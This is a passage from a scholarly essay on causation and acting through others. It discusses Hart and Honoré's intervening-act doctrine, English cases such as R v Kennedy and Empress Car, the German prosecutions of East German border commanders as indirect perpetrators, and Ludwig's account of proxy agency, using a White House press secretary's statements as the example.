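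Hart and Honoré saw a voluntary act as both a goal and a barrier in tracing causes. Suppose a man dies and a doctor finds arsenic in his body. The arsenic only partly explains the death, so we trace further back, to the person who put it in his soup. If she did so freely, knowing what it was, we have found who killed him, and her act is the goal of the search. It is also a barrier, because we do not go on to name the shopkeeper who sold her the arsenic as the cause of death, even though she could not have used it without him. In Bosque's case, we trace the death back through his intoxication to the injection and stop there, before reaching Kennedy.

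John Gardner explains the reasoning behind this in "Causation in the Law", an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Hart and Honoré's book. When people ask for a cause, they want to know what was different from what normally happens. Nobody explains a house fire by pointing to the oxygen in the room. We stop at each new and independent cause as we work back from the result, because it answers the question we asked.

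Gardner sees why we should add the later cause to the explanation, but finds it harder to see why adding it should remove the earlier one. A gunman paid to kill a man contributes exactly what he would have contributed had he acted on his own account. By the same reasoning, Bosque's choice did not reduce Kennedy's contribution. Hart and Honoré can accept this, because they did not deny that earlier acts contribute to a result. Their claim is about which contributions we may call *the* cause when we explain what happened or hold someone responsible for it. This makes the doctrine more defensible, but it also makes "Kennedy did not cause the death" a stronger statement than it appears, since Bosque would probably not have died that night without Kennedy's heroin.

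### Acting in concert

Hart and Honoré attached two further conditions, which summaries of the doctrine often leave out. In the sentence Lord Bingham quoted, the second person must intend "to exploit the situation created by the first" and must not be "acting in concert with him".

The House of Lords had applied this principle before, in *R v Latif* (1996). In Pakistan, Shahzad gave heroin to an informer who he believed would help get it to Britain. A British customs officer brought it into the country as part of an operation to catch the smugglers. Shahzad had intended the heroin to reach Britain, and it did so because he had handed it over. But the Lords held that he had not imported it, because the customs officers knew what they were carrying and were acting for their own purposes. He was still guilty of attempting to evade the ban on importing it. The principle would not have applied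 if a courier working with Shahzad had made the same journey with the heroin.

In its 2005 judgment in *R v Kennedy*, the Court of Appeal had used this condition against Kennedy, relying on his having acted "in concert with the deceased". According to *Practice and Procedure*, a digest from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, the court thought that a jury could convict if both men were "engaged in the one activity of administering the drug". The Lords disagreed, reasoning that because Bosque had committed no crime, the two men were not joint offenders or acting in concert in any meaningful legal sense. They accepted that two people might administer an injection together, but found that Kennedy and Bosque had not done so.

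This reason works for criminal liability but not much beyond it, since two people who carry a piano upstairs act in concert without committing a crime. Kennedy and Bosque also cooperated in an everyday sense, since Bosque asked for the heroin and Kennedy prepared it. But Kennedy's part ended once Bosque had the syringe, and Bosque alone could decide whether to use it. That is a better reason to deny that they injected the heroin together, and it does not depend on what the criminal law prohibits.

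Both conditions limit how far the doctrine applies to principals and intermediaries. An assassin carries out his client's plan for her money, rather than exploiting a situation she happens to have created. Nor does Ben take advantage of Ann's wish to sell her car, as a thief might take advantage of her leaving the keys in it. The sentence from Hart and Honoré does not apply to these cases, so it does not show whether the client caused the death. *Kennedy* does not settle that either, because the only request was from Bosque to Kennedy, and nobody instructed Bosque to inject himself.

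*Finis for Novus Actus?* (Williams, 1989) quotes Hart and Honoré on people who induce others to commit crimes. They wrote that someone who uses "threats, lies or authority" can reasonably be said to cause another to commit a crime. Someone who offers a bribe or disinterested advice does not cause it in this sense, though the other person acts "in consequence of" the offer or advice. On their view, the assassin kills in consequence of the client's payment, while an official who abuses their authority may cause a subordinate to kill. Williams thought it clearer to say that the instigator may be a cause in fact in all these cases, but that we can impute the crime to the instigator's words only if they used threats, lies or authority.

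The difference matters for orders. Williams's kettle remark covers telling someone that an act is his duty, and he concludes that this does not cause the act. Hart and Honoré's passage allows that authority can cause it. Lord Bingham quoted the kettle remark and the sentence about exploiting a situation as classic statements of one principle. Both lead to the same result for Bosque, but they may lead to different results for a soldier who obeys a commander.

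### The unlocked tap

Nine years before *Kennedy*, the House of Lords held that a company caused pollution even though a stranger may have released the diesel. In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998), the company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river. A low barrier surrounded the tank to catch spills, but the company had fitted a pipe from the tank to a drum outside the barrier. The tank's tap had no lock. On 20 March 1995 someone opened it, and all the diesel ran into the drum, overflowed and entered the river.

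Nobody found out who had done it. Local people had long opposed the company, and a public inquiry into a disputed footpath was due the next day. The prosecution charged the company with causing polluting matter to enter controlled waters. The company answered that it had only created a situation in which someone else could cause the pollution.

Lord Hoffmann rejected this answer. He said the statute required the company to have done something that caused the pollution, though not necessarily its immediate cause, and that maintaining the tank counted as doing something. He then argued that when we attribute responsibility, what counts as a cause depends on "the rule by which the responsibility is being attributed". In his example, a man leaves the radio in his car overnight and a thief takes it. For the purposes of the thief's trial, the thief caused the loss, but if this is the third such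 theft in a year, the man's wife may fairly say that it was his own fault. A rule that makes companies responsible for keeping oil out of rivers can similarly include a responsibility to guard against vandals. Lord Hoffmann held that under such a rule a stranger's act prevents liability only if it was extraordinary, and that vandalism is not extraordinary.

Earlier courts had found the same facts difficult. In one case, an intruder had opened a company's unlocked oil valve at night, and in 1971 a court quashed the company's conviction. The following year, in *Alphacell Ltd v Woodward*, the House of Lords warned against treating that decision as a rule for every case in which a third party intervenes.

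In *Kennedy*, the Lords distinguished *Empress Car* instead of overruling it. They said that the earlier decision had interpreted one statute, which makes polluters liable without proof of fault, and had not laid down general rules about causation in the criminal law. This is reasonable as legal interpretation, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that a free choice removes a causal connection that would otherwise exist. If a free choice did that, the company could not have caused the pollution, whatever Parliament wanted. *Empress Car* supports the more modest view that the earlier act remains a cause, and that the purpose of a rule determines whether we count it.

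The case also distinguishes causing a result from performing the act that led to it. The Lords held that the company caused oil to enter the river, but nobody suggested that the company opened the tap.

### Choices that someone else can expect

Feinberg, who named the accordion effect, criticised Hart and Honoré's doctrine in "Causing Voluntary Actions". He saw nothing mysterious in causing someone to act voluntarily, since people often trigger each other's acts, sometimes on purpose. He proposed that the more expectable human behaviour is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the connection between an earlier act and the result.

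He also compared people to guns with lighter or heavier triggers. If a slight stimulus is enough to make someone act, that person's own character explains most of the act, but the stronger the stimulus needed, the more the other person's conduct explains it.

Du Bois-Pedain uses Feinberg's ideas to explain a recent English case, *R v Wallace*. Wallace poured acid over her former partner while he slept, intending to disfigure him so badly that nobody else would want him. He spent months in a coma and woke to constant pain and worsening disability. He hoped to improve until doctors ruled that out. He then moved to Belgium and asked for euthanasia, which is legal there under certain conditions. Belgian doctors confirmed that he was of sound mind and had made a voluntary, well-considered request, and they gave him a lethal injection.

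On a simple reading of Hart and Honoré's formula, the man's request was a voluntary intervening act, and so were the doctors' injections. Yet it seems wrong to say that his death had nothing to do with the acid. Du Bois-Pedain points out that it took a great deal to make him choose death, since he had clung to life until his injuries left him no prospect of recovery. A defender of Hart and Honoré could plausibly reply that a person in unbearable pain doesn't have a fair choice, but then whether a choice is "free" depends on how much pressure the earlier act created, which is close to what Feinberg proposed measuring. The Court of Appeal let the murder charge go to the jury and asked whether suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury acquitted Wallace of murder, so the case did not produce agreement that she had killed him.

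Kennedy's own case is harder for Feinberg, because his two ideas give opposite answers. It is entirely expectable that a man who asks for heroin, pays for it and receives it in a loaded syringe will inject it, so by that standard Kennedy caused the injection. But Bosque needed no persuading, so the trigger was light and the explanation lies mostly in Bosque himself. Du Bois-Pedain remarks that a philosopher might also find it strange to treat an addict who wants his next dose as a model of free choice.

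Du Bois-Pedain would also treat some cases differently because the earlier person intended the result. In *R v Field*, the defendant secretly drugged an older man for months to make him doubt his sanity, hoping to inherit under his will. Field later encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, and the man died from the effects of the alcohol and a sedative. The trial judge told the jury that the victim's decision to drink would be informed only if he knew that Field meant the drink to kill him. Du Bois-Pedain objects that the victim knew he was drinking whisky. On her account, Field is connected to the death because he worked to bring it about and deliberately exploited the weakness he had helped to create, and someone who does that cannot excuse himself by saying that his final act was a small one.

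This would separate Kennedy from the client who hires an assassin. Kennedy expected Bosque to inject himself but did not want him to die, whereas the client wants the assassin's victim to die. The difference suggests that the assassin's freedom is a weaker reason for denying that the client caused the death than Bosque's freedom is in Kennedy's case. It does not show that the client killed anyone, since a person can want a result and have someone else produce it.

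### Are free choices special causes?

Michael Moore doubts that free choices can break causal chains. Andrew Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, describes him as a physicalist, someone who thinks all causation consists of continuing physical processes, such as the one from a trigger to a wound. Moore follows Davidson in holding that reasons are causes. People make deliberate choices for reasons, and those reasons have causes of their own. A choice is therefore an effect as well as a cause, so it cannot be a new beginning independent of what came before.

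Moore accepts that causal influence can fade, and compares it to ripples that weaken as they travel across a pond. That would explain why a grandmother does not cause a murder by giving birth to the murderer's father. This idea would not help Kennedy much, because Bosque injected himself almost as soon as he had the syringe.

Simester agrees with Moore that choices have causes, but thinks this misses the important question, which is whether one particular person caused the choice. He compares acting on other people to dropping a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream that later divides in two. You decide where the ball goes in, but so many other forces act on it that you can't control which channel it enters. An adult's decision likewise depends on a lifetime of influences, and someone who merely provides an opportunity contributes very little to it. But fear of a threat can dominate the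 decision, as though the ball had an engine that drove it through the current.

The comparison works well for opportunities but less well for instructions, which Simester's example does not cover. A client who hires an assassin chooses someone who is likely to agree and tells him what result she wants, rather than leaving the outcome to the current. He then corrects for obstacles. He remains free to refuse, but if he accepts, his skill makes the result more likely to match her plan. So although a stranger's free choice can make an outcome less predictable, the free choice of an intermediary who has agreed to help can make it more predictable.

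### A rule about fairness

Simester ultimately does not rest the rule on metaphysics. He imagines a man who assaults someone and leaves him unconscious in a dangerous part of a city. A member of a rival gang finds the victim and shoots him dead. The attacker foresaw that this might happen, but under the criminal law he has not killed the victim. In a New Zealand case, a man beat a woman and left her unconscious on a beach below the high-water mark, where she drowned when the tide came in. The courts treated him as having caused her death. Both attackers left someone helpless in foreseeable danger, but in the city the danger came from another person.

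Simester concludes that the rule about free, deliberate and informed acts is a moral one. He bases it on the principle that people should control their own criminal liability, so nobody should be able to deliberately make another person guilty of a crime. Without the rule, the gang member could turn an assault into a homicide for which the attacker would be answerable.

Differences between branches of law and between countries support this reading. Under the law of civil wrongs, a decorator who left a house unlocked while he went out had to pay for what a thief stole from it, although no court would have convicted him of theft. In 2009 Scotland's highest criminal court declined to follow the English approach to drug deaths, holding that a user's deliberate decision to take a drug does not necessarily break the chain of causation between a reckless supplier and the death. Free will is presumably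 the same in Scotland and England, so the courts were probably not disagreeing about metaphysics.

Glanville Williams would have accepted much of this. As du Bois-Pedain notes, he said that we can study the causes of human behaviour like any others, and that his doctrine of autonomy was not "a scientific theory about the universe". He thought the law should hold responsible the last person who made a free and informed choice, together with any accomplices. He also argued that if someone who encourages a crime caused it, that person would be a perpetrator, and the law would not have needed separate rules for accomplices. Du Bois-Pedain replies that those rules could define and limit an accomplice's responsibility even if the accomplice is among the causes of the crime.

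In more recent work, Simester holds that rules about intervening acts determine when we may join two separate causal chains, rather than when a single chain is broken. One chain might run from the beating to the woman lying on the beach, and the other from the tide to her drowning. In *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, Findlay Stark (2025) doubts that these rules should stop limiting responsibility. He suggests that English law could ask separately whether someone caused a result and whether it is fair to attribute the result to that person, as German criminal theory does. He notes that the English courts already say that supplying a drug can contribute to a dangerous overdose without causing it.

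Stark's separation explains Kennedy's case better than simply saying that he did not cause the death. Kennedy's act contributed to the death, but he did not inject Bosque. A court had good reason not to treat him as though he had, because a user's own choice to take a drug should not make its seller guilty of killing him.

That reason is much weaker when the earlier person asked for the result. An assassin who carries out a contract does not impose an unwanted killing on his client. He has the power to make her answerable for a death, but she gave him that power so that he would use it.

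## The commanders and the border guards: giving an order as a way of acting

In 1994 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that three East German leaders had killed seven people at the border with West Germany, although border guards had laid the mines and fired the shots. The court held that leaders can kill through subordinates who know what they are doing, even if those subordinates are fully guilty themselves. In *Kennedy*, by contrast, the House of Lords treated an informed adult's act as his alone.

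### From the council to the border

*Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (European Court of Human Rights, 2001) reports that about two and a half million people fled East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961. East Germany then built the Berlin Wall and installed mines and automatic firing devices along other parts of the border. Prosecutors later put the number of deaths there at 264, while a private working party put it at 938.

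The National Defence Council directed the country's defence and usually met twice a year. The defence minister based his annual orders on its decisions, and the commanders of the border regiments carried out those orders. In 1962 the council decided that the guards' orders should require them to arrest "border violators" or, if necessary, "annihilate" them. The minister left that word out of his orders from 1976, but the practice stayed the same. Superiors praised guards who stopped a fugitive, even if they had killed him, while guards on duty when someone got across could expect a military prosecutor to investigate them.

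Heinz Kessler, Fritz Streletz and Hans Albrecht sat on the council and took part in decisions to keep and extend the minefields. They knew what the mines did. One type fatally wounded 75% of the game animals it was fired at in tests. Kessler asked in 1971 whether this type could be loaded with hard rubber balls instead, but Erich Honecker, the party leader, decided against it. All three were present in May 1974 when Honecker said that guards must go on using their firearms ruthlessly and that those who fired should be commended.

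Five of the seven victims set off mines, and guards shot the other two. One of the two who were shot was Michael-Horst Schmidt, aged 20, who tried to climb the Wall with a ladder on 1 December 1984. Two guards hit him in the back with automatic fire. He had bled to death by the time he reached a hospital two hours later, but would probably have survived with quicker treatment. The guards' superiors commended them and criticised only the amount of ammunition they had used.

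### The convictions

In 1993 the Berlin Regional Court convicted Kessler and Streletz of inciting homicide and Albrecht of aiding it. It held that the three men had not controlled the killings, because the person with the gun ultimately decided whether and how to shoot. The BGH disagreed and changed all three convictions to homicide committed through others, which German lawyers call indirect perpetration. In 1997 the Regional Court convicted Egon Krenz, East Germany's leader for a few weeks in 1989, on the same basis for four shootings. The BGH upheld his conviction in 1999.

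| Defendant | Regional Court's verdict | Final verdict | Final sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | Incitement | Homicide through others | 7 years 6 months |
| Streletz | Incitement | Homicide through others | 5 years 6 months |
| Albrecht | Aiding | Homicide through others | 5 years 1 month, including earlier sentences |
| Krenz | Homicide through others | Homicide through others | 6 years 6 months |

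The new verdict did not change Kessler's and Streletz's sentences, because German law sets the same range of penalties for inciting a homicide as for committing one. Albrecht's sentence rose from four years and six months, because that term was below the five-year minimum for homicide and had been possible only because he was convicted as a helper.

Kessler, Streletz and Krenz complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had punished them for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. In 2001 the court unanimously rejected the complaint. It left each man's criminal responsibility to the German courts and asked only whether the law at the time had defined the offences clearly enough. The ruling therefore adds no support to the view that the leaders killed anyone.

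Under the East German criminal code, a person could commit a crime through someone else only if that other person was not responsible for it. The German courts agreed that under this code the leaders had incited murder, for which the minimum sentence was ten years. They applied West German law, under which the leaders were killers, because it was more lenient. The leaders' classification depended on which code applied, which is a good reason not to treat the verdict as a discovery about who killed Schmidt.

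The BGH did not decide whether each guard was guilty, because it thought this made no difference to the leaders' guilt. It had already held, in the case of the guards who shot Schmidt, that such guards could be perpetrators and not just helpers. German courts convicted guards, and one convicted guard brought his own complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, *K.-H. W. v. Germany*.

### When the leaders acted

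The BGH also had to decide how many offences the leaders had committed. The seven deaths occurred in different places over 18 years, and the guards involved had clearly committed separate acts. But the court held that the number of offences depends on each defendant's own contribution. The leaders had acted by taking part in the council's decisions, so several deaths that followed from one decision could belong to one offence. Because the trial court had not established when each decision reached the guards, the BGH treated all seven deaths as a single offence, which favoured the defendants.

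This reasoning fits Goldman's act trees well. The court started from something Kessler did himself at a meeting and held that by doing it he killed people. It did not move the guard's pulling of the trigger onto Kessler's tree, which would have broken the rule that the same agent performs every act on a tree. We might add a line to Ann's tree for selling her car in the same way, but it is difficult to explain what entitles us to add it.

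### Acting on someone else's words

Hart and Honoré's rule about voluntary intervening acts suggests that we should not add it. But they gave a separate account of inducement, which covers orders, requests, threats and advice. On this account, a second person acts in consequence of what a first person said or did if the following conditions hold:

- The second person knows what the first said or did and understands its significance.
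- It is at least part of the second person's reason for acting.
- The second person forms the intention to act only afterwards.
- The first person intends the second to do the act. (Advice is an exception, since an adviser may not mind whether anyone follows it.)

A guard who shot because of his orders meets all four conditions, but one who shot a fugitive out of a private grudge does not meet the second, even if he was under orders to shoot. After two guards shot Lutz Schmidt in 1987, they received medals, extra leave and 300 marks each. A guard who fired to earn such a reward still acted on a reason that his superiors had given him.

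The third condition distinguishes inducing someone from helping him. The Regional Court relied on the same distinction when it applied East German law. It said that helping requires someone who has already decided to commit the crime, whereas the leaders had brought about the guards' decision.

Establishing that one person gave another a reason to act requires different knowledge from establishing a physical cause. We rely on generalisations about sparks and fuel to say that a spark caused a fire. But when we say that a guard fired because of an order, we make a claim about his reason on that occasion, and his own honest account is good evidence for it. The claim does not imply that he would fire again in the same circumstances, or that another guard would have fired. Hart and Honoré could therefore accept both that the order led to the shooting and that the shooting was voluntary.

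Their account connects the council to a guard only indirectly. A guard knew his officers' orders, but he did not need to know what the council had decided. The council gave the minister a reason to issue his orders, the minister gave the regimental commanders a reason to issue theirs, and so on down the chain of command. The BGH made a similar point about East German law, which treated the superiors who gave the criminal orders as perpetrators. The council members had led these superiors to give those orders.

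Inducement explains how the leaders were connected to the deaths, but it does not settle whether they killed anyone. When Ann asks Ben to raise his finger, her request also meets the four conditions, yet she does not move his finger.

### Only the guard killed

The American criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish argued in 1985 that someone who gets another person to commit a crime does not commit it. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Capps explains that this argument rests on the rule about voluntary intervening acts, which Kadish treated as a limit on what can count as committing a crime.

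Without a further rule, people who order murders would escape punishment for them. The law of complicity supplies this rule by making the accomplice guilty of the crime the other person commits. Lawyers call this derivative liability, because it depends on what someone else has done. Confusingly, they also call the person who commits the crime the "principal", so the guard is the principal and the commander is the accomplice. On Kadish's view, Kessler's tree has a line for getting guards to shoot fugitives but no line for killing fugitives.

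Gardner also thinks that the person who gives the order does not kill, but he gives causation a larger role. "My actions include my actions of contributing to your actions," he writes. An accomplice makes a difference to the world through what the perpetrator does and has to answer for that difference.

This raises a problem that Gardner discusses, of how to judge wrongs that others will commit whatever one does. There were many such cases at the border. Albrecht had one voice on a council that had 14 members in 1971, and Honecker dominated it. If Albrecht had objected, the mines would probably have stayed. A single guard who refused to serve at the Wall might not have saved anyone either, since the army could send someone else. If people were responsible only when they individually made a difference, nearly everyone could therefore be excused. It is more plausible that each contributed to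 the deaths as part of a group whose members together made the difference.

Kadish's view fits the way English speakers use "kill", and it keeps the guard's act separate from the leaders'. Its main difficulty is that it makes the leaders' guilt depend on the guards having done wrong. The BGH noted that its own approach avoided the sometimes difficult question of whether the person who pulled the trigger acted in good faith. A defender of Kadish's view can reply that the leaders' guilt requires only that the shooting was wrong, not that the guard was to blame for it. A frightened 19-year-old conscript might have an excuse for a shooting that was still wrong.

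### Killing through an organisation

The German criminal law scholar Claus Roxin thinks that whoever controls a crime commits it. He identifies three main ways to control a crime that someone else carries out. A person can force the other to act, create or exploit the other's mistake, or use an organisation whose members are easily replaced. The leader of an organisation like this need not know who will carry out an order, because if one member refuses, another will do it. German writers call such a leader a *Schreibtischtäter*, someone who commits crimes from a desk.

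The BGH adopted a version of this theory. It accepted that someone who gets a fully responsible adult to commit a crime does not normally commit it through him. But it made an exception for organisations structured so that the leader's contribution leads almost automatically to the crime. For the exception to apply, the leader must know this, exploit the subordinates' unconditional readiness to act, and want the result as the outcome of his own conduct. The court had in mind states and military hierarchies, but also organised crime and businesses.

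International law allows for the same idea. Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers anyone who commits a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". The next subparagraph deals separately with people who order a crime, so under the treaty ordering a crime is not by itself a way of committing it.

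Several German scholars, including Hans-Heinrich Jescheck and Günther Jakobs, reject the idea of a perpetrator behind a perpetrator. They argue that if the law holds the guard fully responsible, it cannot also treat him as the leader's tool. They prefer to say that leaders and subordinates commit the crime jointly, though Jakobs also allows that the leaders may be inciters. Roxin answers that people who commit a crime jointly decide on it together and divide the work, whereas a leader at headquarters leaves others, whom he may never have met, to carry out the whole crime. Roxin's answer is a good reason to deny that Kessler and the guards killed Schmidt jointly, but it does not show that Kessler was more than an inciter.

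The guards' replaceability also gives less support than it seems to for the claim that the leaders controlled each killing. The army could replace any guard before his shift, but nobody could have replaced the two guards in the seconds when Schmidt was on his ladder. The system also didn't stop everyone. Peter Schultze had already fallen to safety on the western side when guards shot his friend Lutz Schmidt. The leaders had firm control over how dangerous it was to cross the border, but much less over whether a particular person died there.

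The BGH's best support is the wording of the statute, which counts anyone who commits an offence "through another" as a perpetrator. According to the court, the legislature deliberately left open whether this applies when the intermediary is fully responsible. The judges had to choose a rule, and under theirs, taking part in certain decisions counts as committing homicide. In Goldman's terms, this is conventional generation. The rule makes the legal verdict correct in Germany, but a legislature could have chosen the opposite rule, as East Germany's did.

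### The killing as the commander's vicarious act

Alternatively, the killing may have been the commander's act as well as the guard's. On Lusson's account of vicarious action, a person can act through someone who does what she demands, and her reasons for making the demand explain the act. On this account, the commander kills vicariously through the guard, who kills directly.

We can see the appeal of treating an order as a way of acting by asking why guards shot at people with ladders. A guard might say that he had orders, which explains why he fired but not what the shooting was for. The leaders wanted to keep East Germans from leaving, an aim the guard may not have shared or thought about. Anscombe's man at the pump had a series of aims of his own, but at the border the later aims in the series were the leaders', even though the guard made the movements.

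The account improves on Roxin's by explaining the connection through the order's purpose rather than how likely people were to obey it. It also does not reduce the guard's responsibility, since one act can have two sets of reasons behind it.

But a person's reasons can explain an act that the person did not perform. A customer's reasons for ordering an omelette explain why the cook breaks three eggs, but the customer has not broken any eggs. A supporter of the account could say that the customer breaks them vicariously, but "vicariously" then seems to mean little more than getting someone else to do something for one's own reasons, and Kadish could accept that the leaders did that. To go further, the supporter has to show that a vicarious act is something the commander does, rather than a name for the commander's relation to what the guard does.

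### Changing the case

Suppose a remote post has only one guard and the army has nobody to replace him. He receives the usual order and shoots a fugitive. On Kadish's and Lusson's views, the lack of a replacement makes no difference. On Roxin's, the commander would be only an inciter, because he no longer has the control that comes from replaceable subordinates. This is hard to accept, because he gave the same order for the same reasons and the guard obeyed it in the same way. The BGH's version handles this case better, since it depends on whether obedience was reliable, not on whether a substitute was available. But if reliability is enough, a client with one perfectly loyal assassin also seems to be a killer, and the organisation no longer seems essential.

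If the guard refuses and the fugitive escapes, nobody has been killed, but Kadish and Roxin differ on what the commander tried to do. On Kadish's view he tried to get someone to kill, while on Roxin's he may have attempted a killing himself, as if his gun had jammed. That comparison is strained, because the guard considered the order and decided against it. East Germany's criminal code even protected soldiers who refused orders that violated international law or the criminal law, although the guards' training and the threat of investigation pushed them to obey. Roxin's theory applies most clearly if a second guard takes over and kills the fugitive instead, since the first guard's refusal then made no difference to the commander's success. Even in that case, the death came about because the second guard chose to obey.

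Finally, suppose that a retired officer only gives advice. Over a beer, he tells a guard that he would shoot if he were in the guard's place, because people who let fugitives through get into trouble. The guard follows the advice. On Kadish's view, this is much like an order, provided that the officer meant to encourage a killing, but on Roxin's view it is not, because the officer controls nothing. On Lusson's view, the officer made no demand, so he has no reasons for one that could explain the shooting.

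The last two views are right to treat orders differently from advice. An adviser gives the guard reasons to weigh, whereas a commander wants him to stop weighing them and do as he is told. Hart made this intention a central feature of commands in his later work. The difference does not depend on the wording, since a general's "suggestion" may leave no more room for deliberation than an explicit order. In 1996 the BGH applied its 1994 ruling to an order to shoot that was only implied.

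An order is therefore more than just another influence on the guard, and this is the best reason for thinking that a commander does something that an adviser does not. But a guard who stops deliberating still has to act. We can say that the commander decided that fugitives would be shot and that the guard shot them, without saying that both did the shooting.

### Full blame without an order

The BGH argued that treating such leaders as anything less than perpetrators would not do justice to the weight of their contribution, and that responsibility often increases with distance from the scene of the crime. Blomberg's work on responsibility for other people's free acts gives a reason to doubt this argument, because he shows how someone can be fully to blame for a killing without having committed it.

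Some philosophers require a special relationship before one person can be responsible for another's act. David Atenasio requires authorisation, though this would be a poor basis for the leaders' guilt if nobody can give another person the authority to commit murder. Eric Wiland requires that the second person take direction from the first. Blomberg thinks that neither is necessary. Stringer gives no order and makes no threat when he gets Mouzone killed by telling Omar the truth.

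Blomberg starts from acts that a person controls directly, such as moving a finger or speaking. If someone is to blame for such an act because he intended and foresaw that it would probably cause a certain harm, and it causes that harm in roughly the way he expected, he is also to blame for the harm. This principle explains why Stringer is to blame for the death when he shoots Mouzone, although he can't control the bullet once it leaves the gun. It also applies when he speaks to Omar. Stringer is fully to blame in both cases, and Omar is also fully to blame in the second, because blame does not have to be divided.

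One objection is that nobody can cause a free act. Blomberg replies with a case in which Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. It may be up to Omar whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if he withholds the antidote, the poison still causes the death. Similarly, Stringer's words can be a cause of what Omar does even though Omar is free to ignore them.

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Marius Usher raise a different objection. They think an agent controls a result only if the causal connection is robust, meaning that it would survive small changes in the circumstances. An independent person in the middle usually makes the connection more fragile. Omar, for example, might see a police car and go home. Blomberg answers that this varies from case to case and that agreements and hierarchies usually make the connection robust. He adds that a murderer who uses an elaborate machine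 is still responsible for the death, even if the machine could easily have failed. The connection is much more robust in the border case than in Omar's revenge, so if Stringer can be fully to blame, the leaders can be too.

How much blame someone deserves also depends on what he intended or could foresee. Schmidt bled to death partly because rescuers at the border had to work unseen, which delayed medical help. If the leaders knew about this practice, they were to blame for how he died as well as for his death. But if guards had tortured a fugitive on their own initiative, the leaders might not have been to blame for that.

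However, we cannot work out who performed an act from who is to blame for it. Blomberg holds that "I didn't do it" is often, but not always, a good excuse. If being fully to blame for a killing made someone the killer, Stringer would have killed Mouzone by passing on a piece of news. Being the killer does not always make someone blameworthy either, since a person can kill by accident and be blameless.

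The BGH was right that the leaders' contribution was grave, but that only supports punishing them severely, which the law of incitement already allowed. Kessler received seven years and six months under both verdicts.

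## The White House spokeswoman: acting through an authorised proxy

On 26 November 2007 Dana Perino, the White House press secretary, read a statement to reporters. The Bush administration had then literally announced something, although Perino did the talking. People who disagree about whether Kessler killed anyone can easily agree about this without first asking how firmly the administration controlled Perino, or whether someone else would have read the statement if she had refused.

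*Proxy Agency* (Ludwig 2017) explains how such sentences can be true and uses Perino as an example. Perino was a proxy, an intermediary authorised to do something that counts as something the principal does.

A briefing three days later shows that the proxy's role can determine who performs the act. In the American Presidency Project's transcript *Press Briefing by Dana Perino* (2007), Perino greets the reporters and says "I have one statement for you". She explains that it comes from the President and is "in his voice", then reads that "Laura and I are deeply saddened" by the death of the former congressman Henry Hyde. The first "I" refers to Perino and the second to George W. Bush, so the condolences were his even though she spoke them in the same way as her own greeting a few seconds earlier.

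### From reading aloud to announcing

Some kinds of act can only be done on purpose. Nobody can search for lost keys by accident, because searching means trying to find something. Nor can two people play chess by accident. They might move the pieces at random and happen to produce a legal sequence of moves, but to play chess they must follow such a pattern intentionally and together.

Some of these acts are possible only because of rules. Ludwig contrasts chess with Robert's Rules of Order, a set of rules for running meetings. People would hold meetings even if nobody had written Robert's Rules, but without the rules of chess there would be no chess. Following the American philosopher John Searle, he calls the rules of chess constitutive, because following them is part of what playing chess consists of. Official announcements also depend on constitutive rules. A person can read a page aloud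 without such rules, but a government can make an official announcement only where people follow rules about what counts as one.

The rules of chess specify how a king may move, but not which piece of wood is the king. The players have to treat the same piece as the king, and if it goes missing they can use a bottle top. The king has what Searle calls a status function, which something can serve only because the people involved accept that it does. Banknotes and national borders have status functions too. Ludwig calls a status function a status role when the person who has it accepts it and must act intentionally to fulfil it. Judges, senators and press secretaries have status roles, but prisoners of war do not, because their captors impose the status on them and enforce its rules with threats.

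A spokesperson's role is to deliver authorised messages where the audience can recognise that she is acting as spokesperson, so the audience also has to accept the arrangement. If Perino had read the same page to her family at dinner, the administration would not have announced anything. When she told the reporters that the Hyde statement was in the President's voice, she made sure they knew whose words they were about to hear.

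In Ludwig's simplest case, all the members of a group authorise a spokesperson by agreeing on a message and on who will deliver it. When she then delivers it, the group commits itself to the audience to act accordingly. Without the authorisation, her words would not commit the group to anything.

He concludes that the proxy's act is only part of the principal's act. The spokesperson is the direct agent of the utterance, but the group is the agent of the announcement, and she "merely takes the last step". Similarly, a single move in chess is only part of a game.

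This structure is easy to miss because English often uses one verb for both the last step of an act and the whole act. All the cases in the table come from Ludwig.

| What the proxy does | What the principal does |
|---|---|
| Someone with a power of attorney signs the documents | The owner sells the house |
| An attorney files the bankruptcy papers | The client files for bankruptcy |
| The Senate ratifies a treaty | The United States enters into it |
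| Congress declares war | The United States declares war |
| A spokesperson announces a layoff | The company announces a layoff |

In the last two rows, the verb means different things for the proxy and the principal, as it does for Ben and Ann. "Ben sold the car" can mean that he found the buyer and signed, while "Ann sold the car" means that she gave up ownership of it for money.

### Whose announcement it was

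Most members of the administration had nothing to do with the statement on 26 November, and some had probably joined after the White House set up its arrangements for speaking to the press. Ludwig replies that people who join an organisation accept its structure, much as someone can accept a contract without reading the fine print. By accepting it, they share in authorising the people who already speak for the organisation. This is plausible for officials who took their jobs voluntarily, but less so for people who were forced to join, and Ludwig acknowledges that those cases need more discussion.

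Proxies can also authorise further proxies, which makes the principal harder to identify. American voters elected Bush, and Perino spoke for his administration, but the voters announced nothing. Similarly, Ludwig thinks that citizens act through the legislators who represent them and are therefore among the agents who make the laws. But citizens do not vote on a bill when their legislators do. So authorising a proxy, even indirectly, does not make a person the author of everything the proxy does under every description. The rules that make Perino's reading count as an announcement also have to specify whose announcement it is.

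Philosophers disagree about what the principal is when it is a group. Pettit (2023) argues in *Five elements of group agency* that the guidance of an authorised spokesperson is one of the things that can organise people into a group agent. Ludwig thinks a spokesperson requires no agent over and above the individuals, only people who accept certain roles and others who deal with them on that basis.

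This dispute does not arise when the principal is one person, and the law uses many of the same rules in both cases. Leow, writing about how the law attributes acts to companies, discusses an opinion by Lord Hoffmann, who later decided the case of the unlocked diesel tap. Some of the rules Hoffmann described apply only to companies, such as the rule that a majority vote of the shareholders to appoint a director counts as the company's decision. He also described the ordinary rules of agency, which apply equally to human beings.

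### Selling a house from abroad

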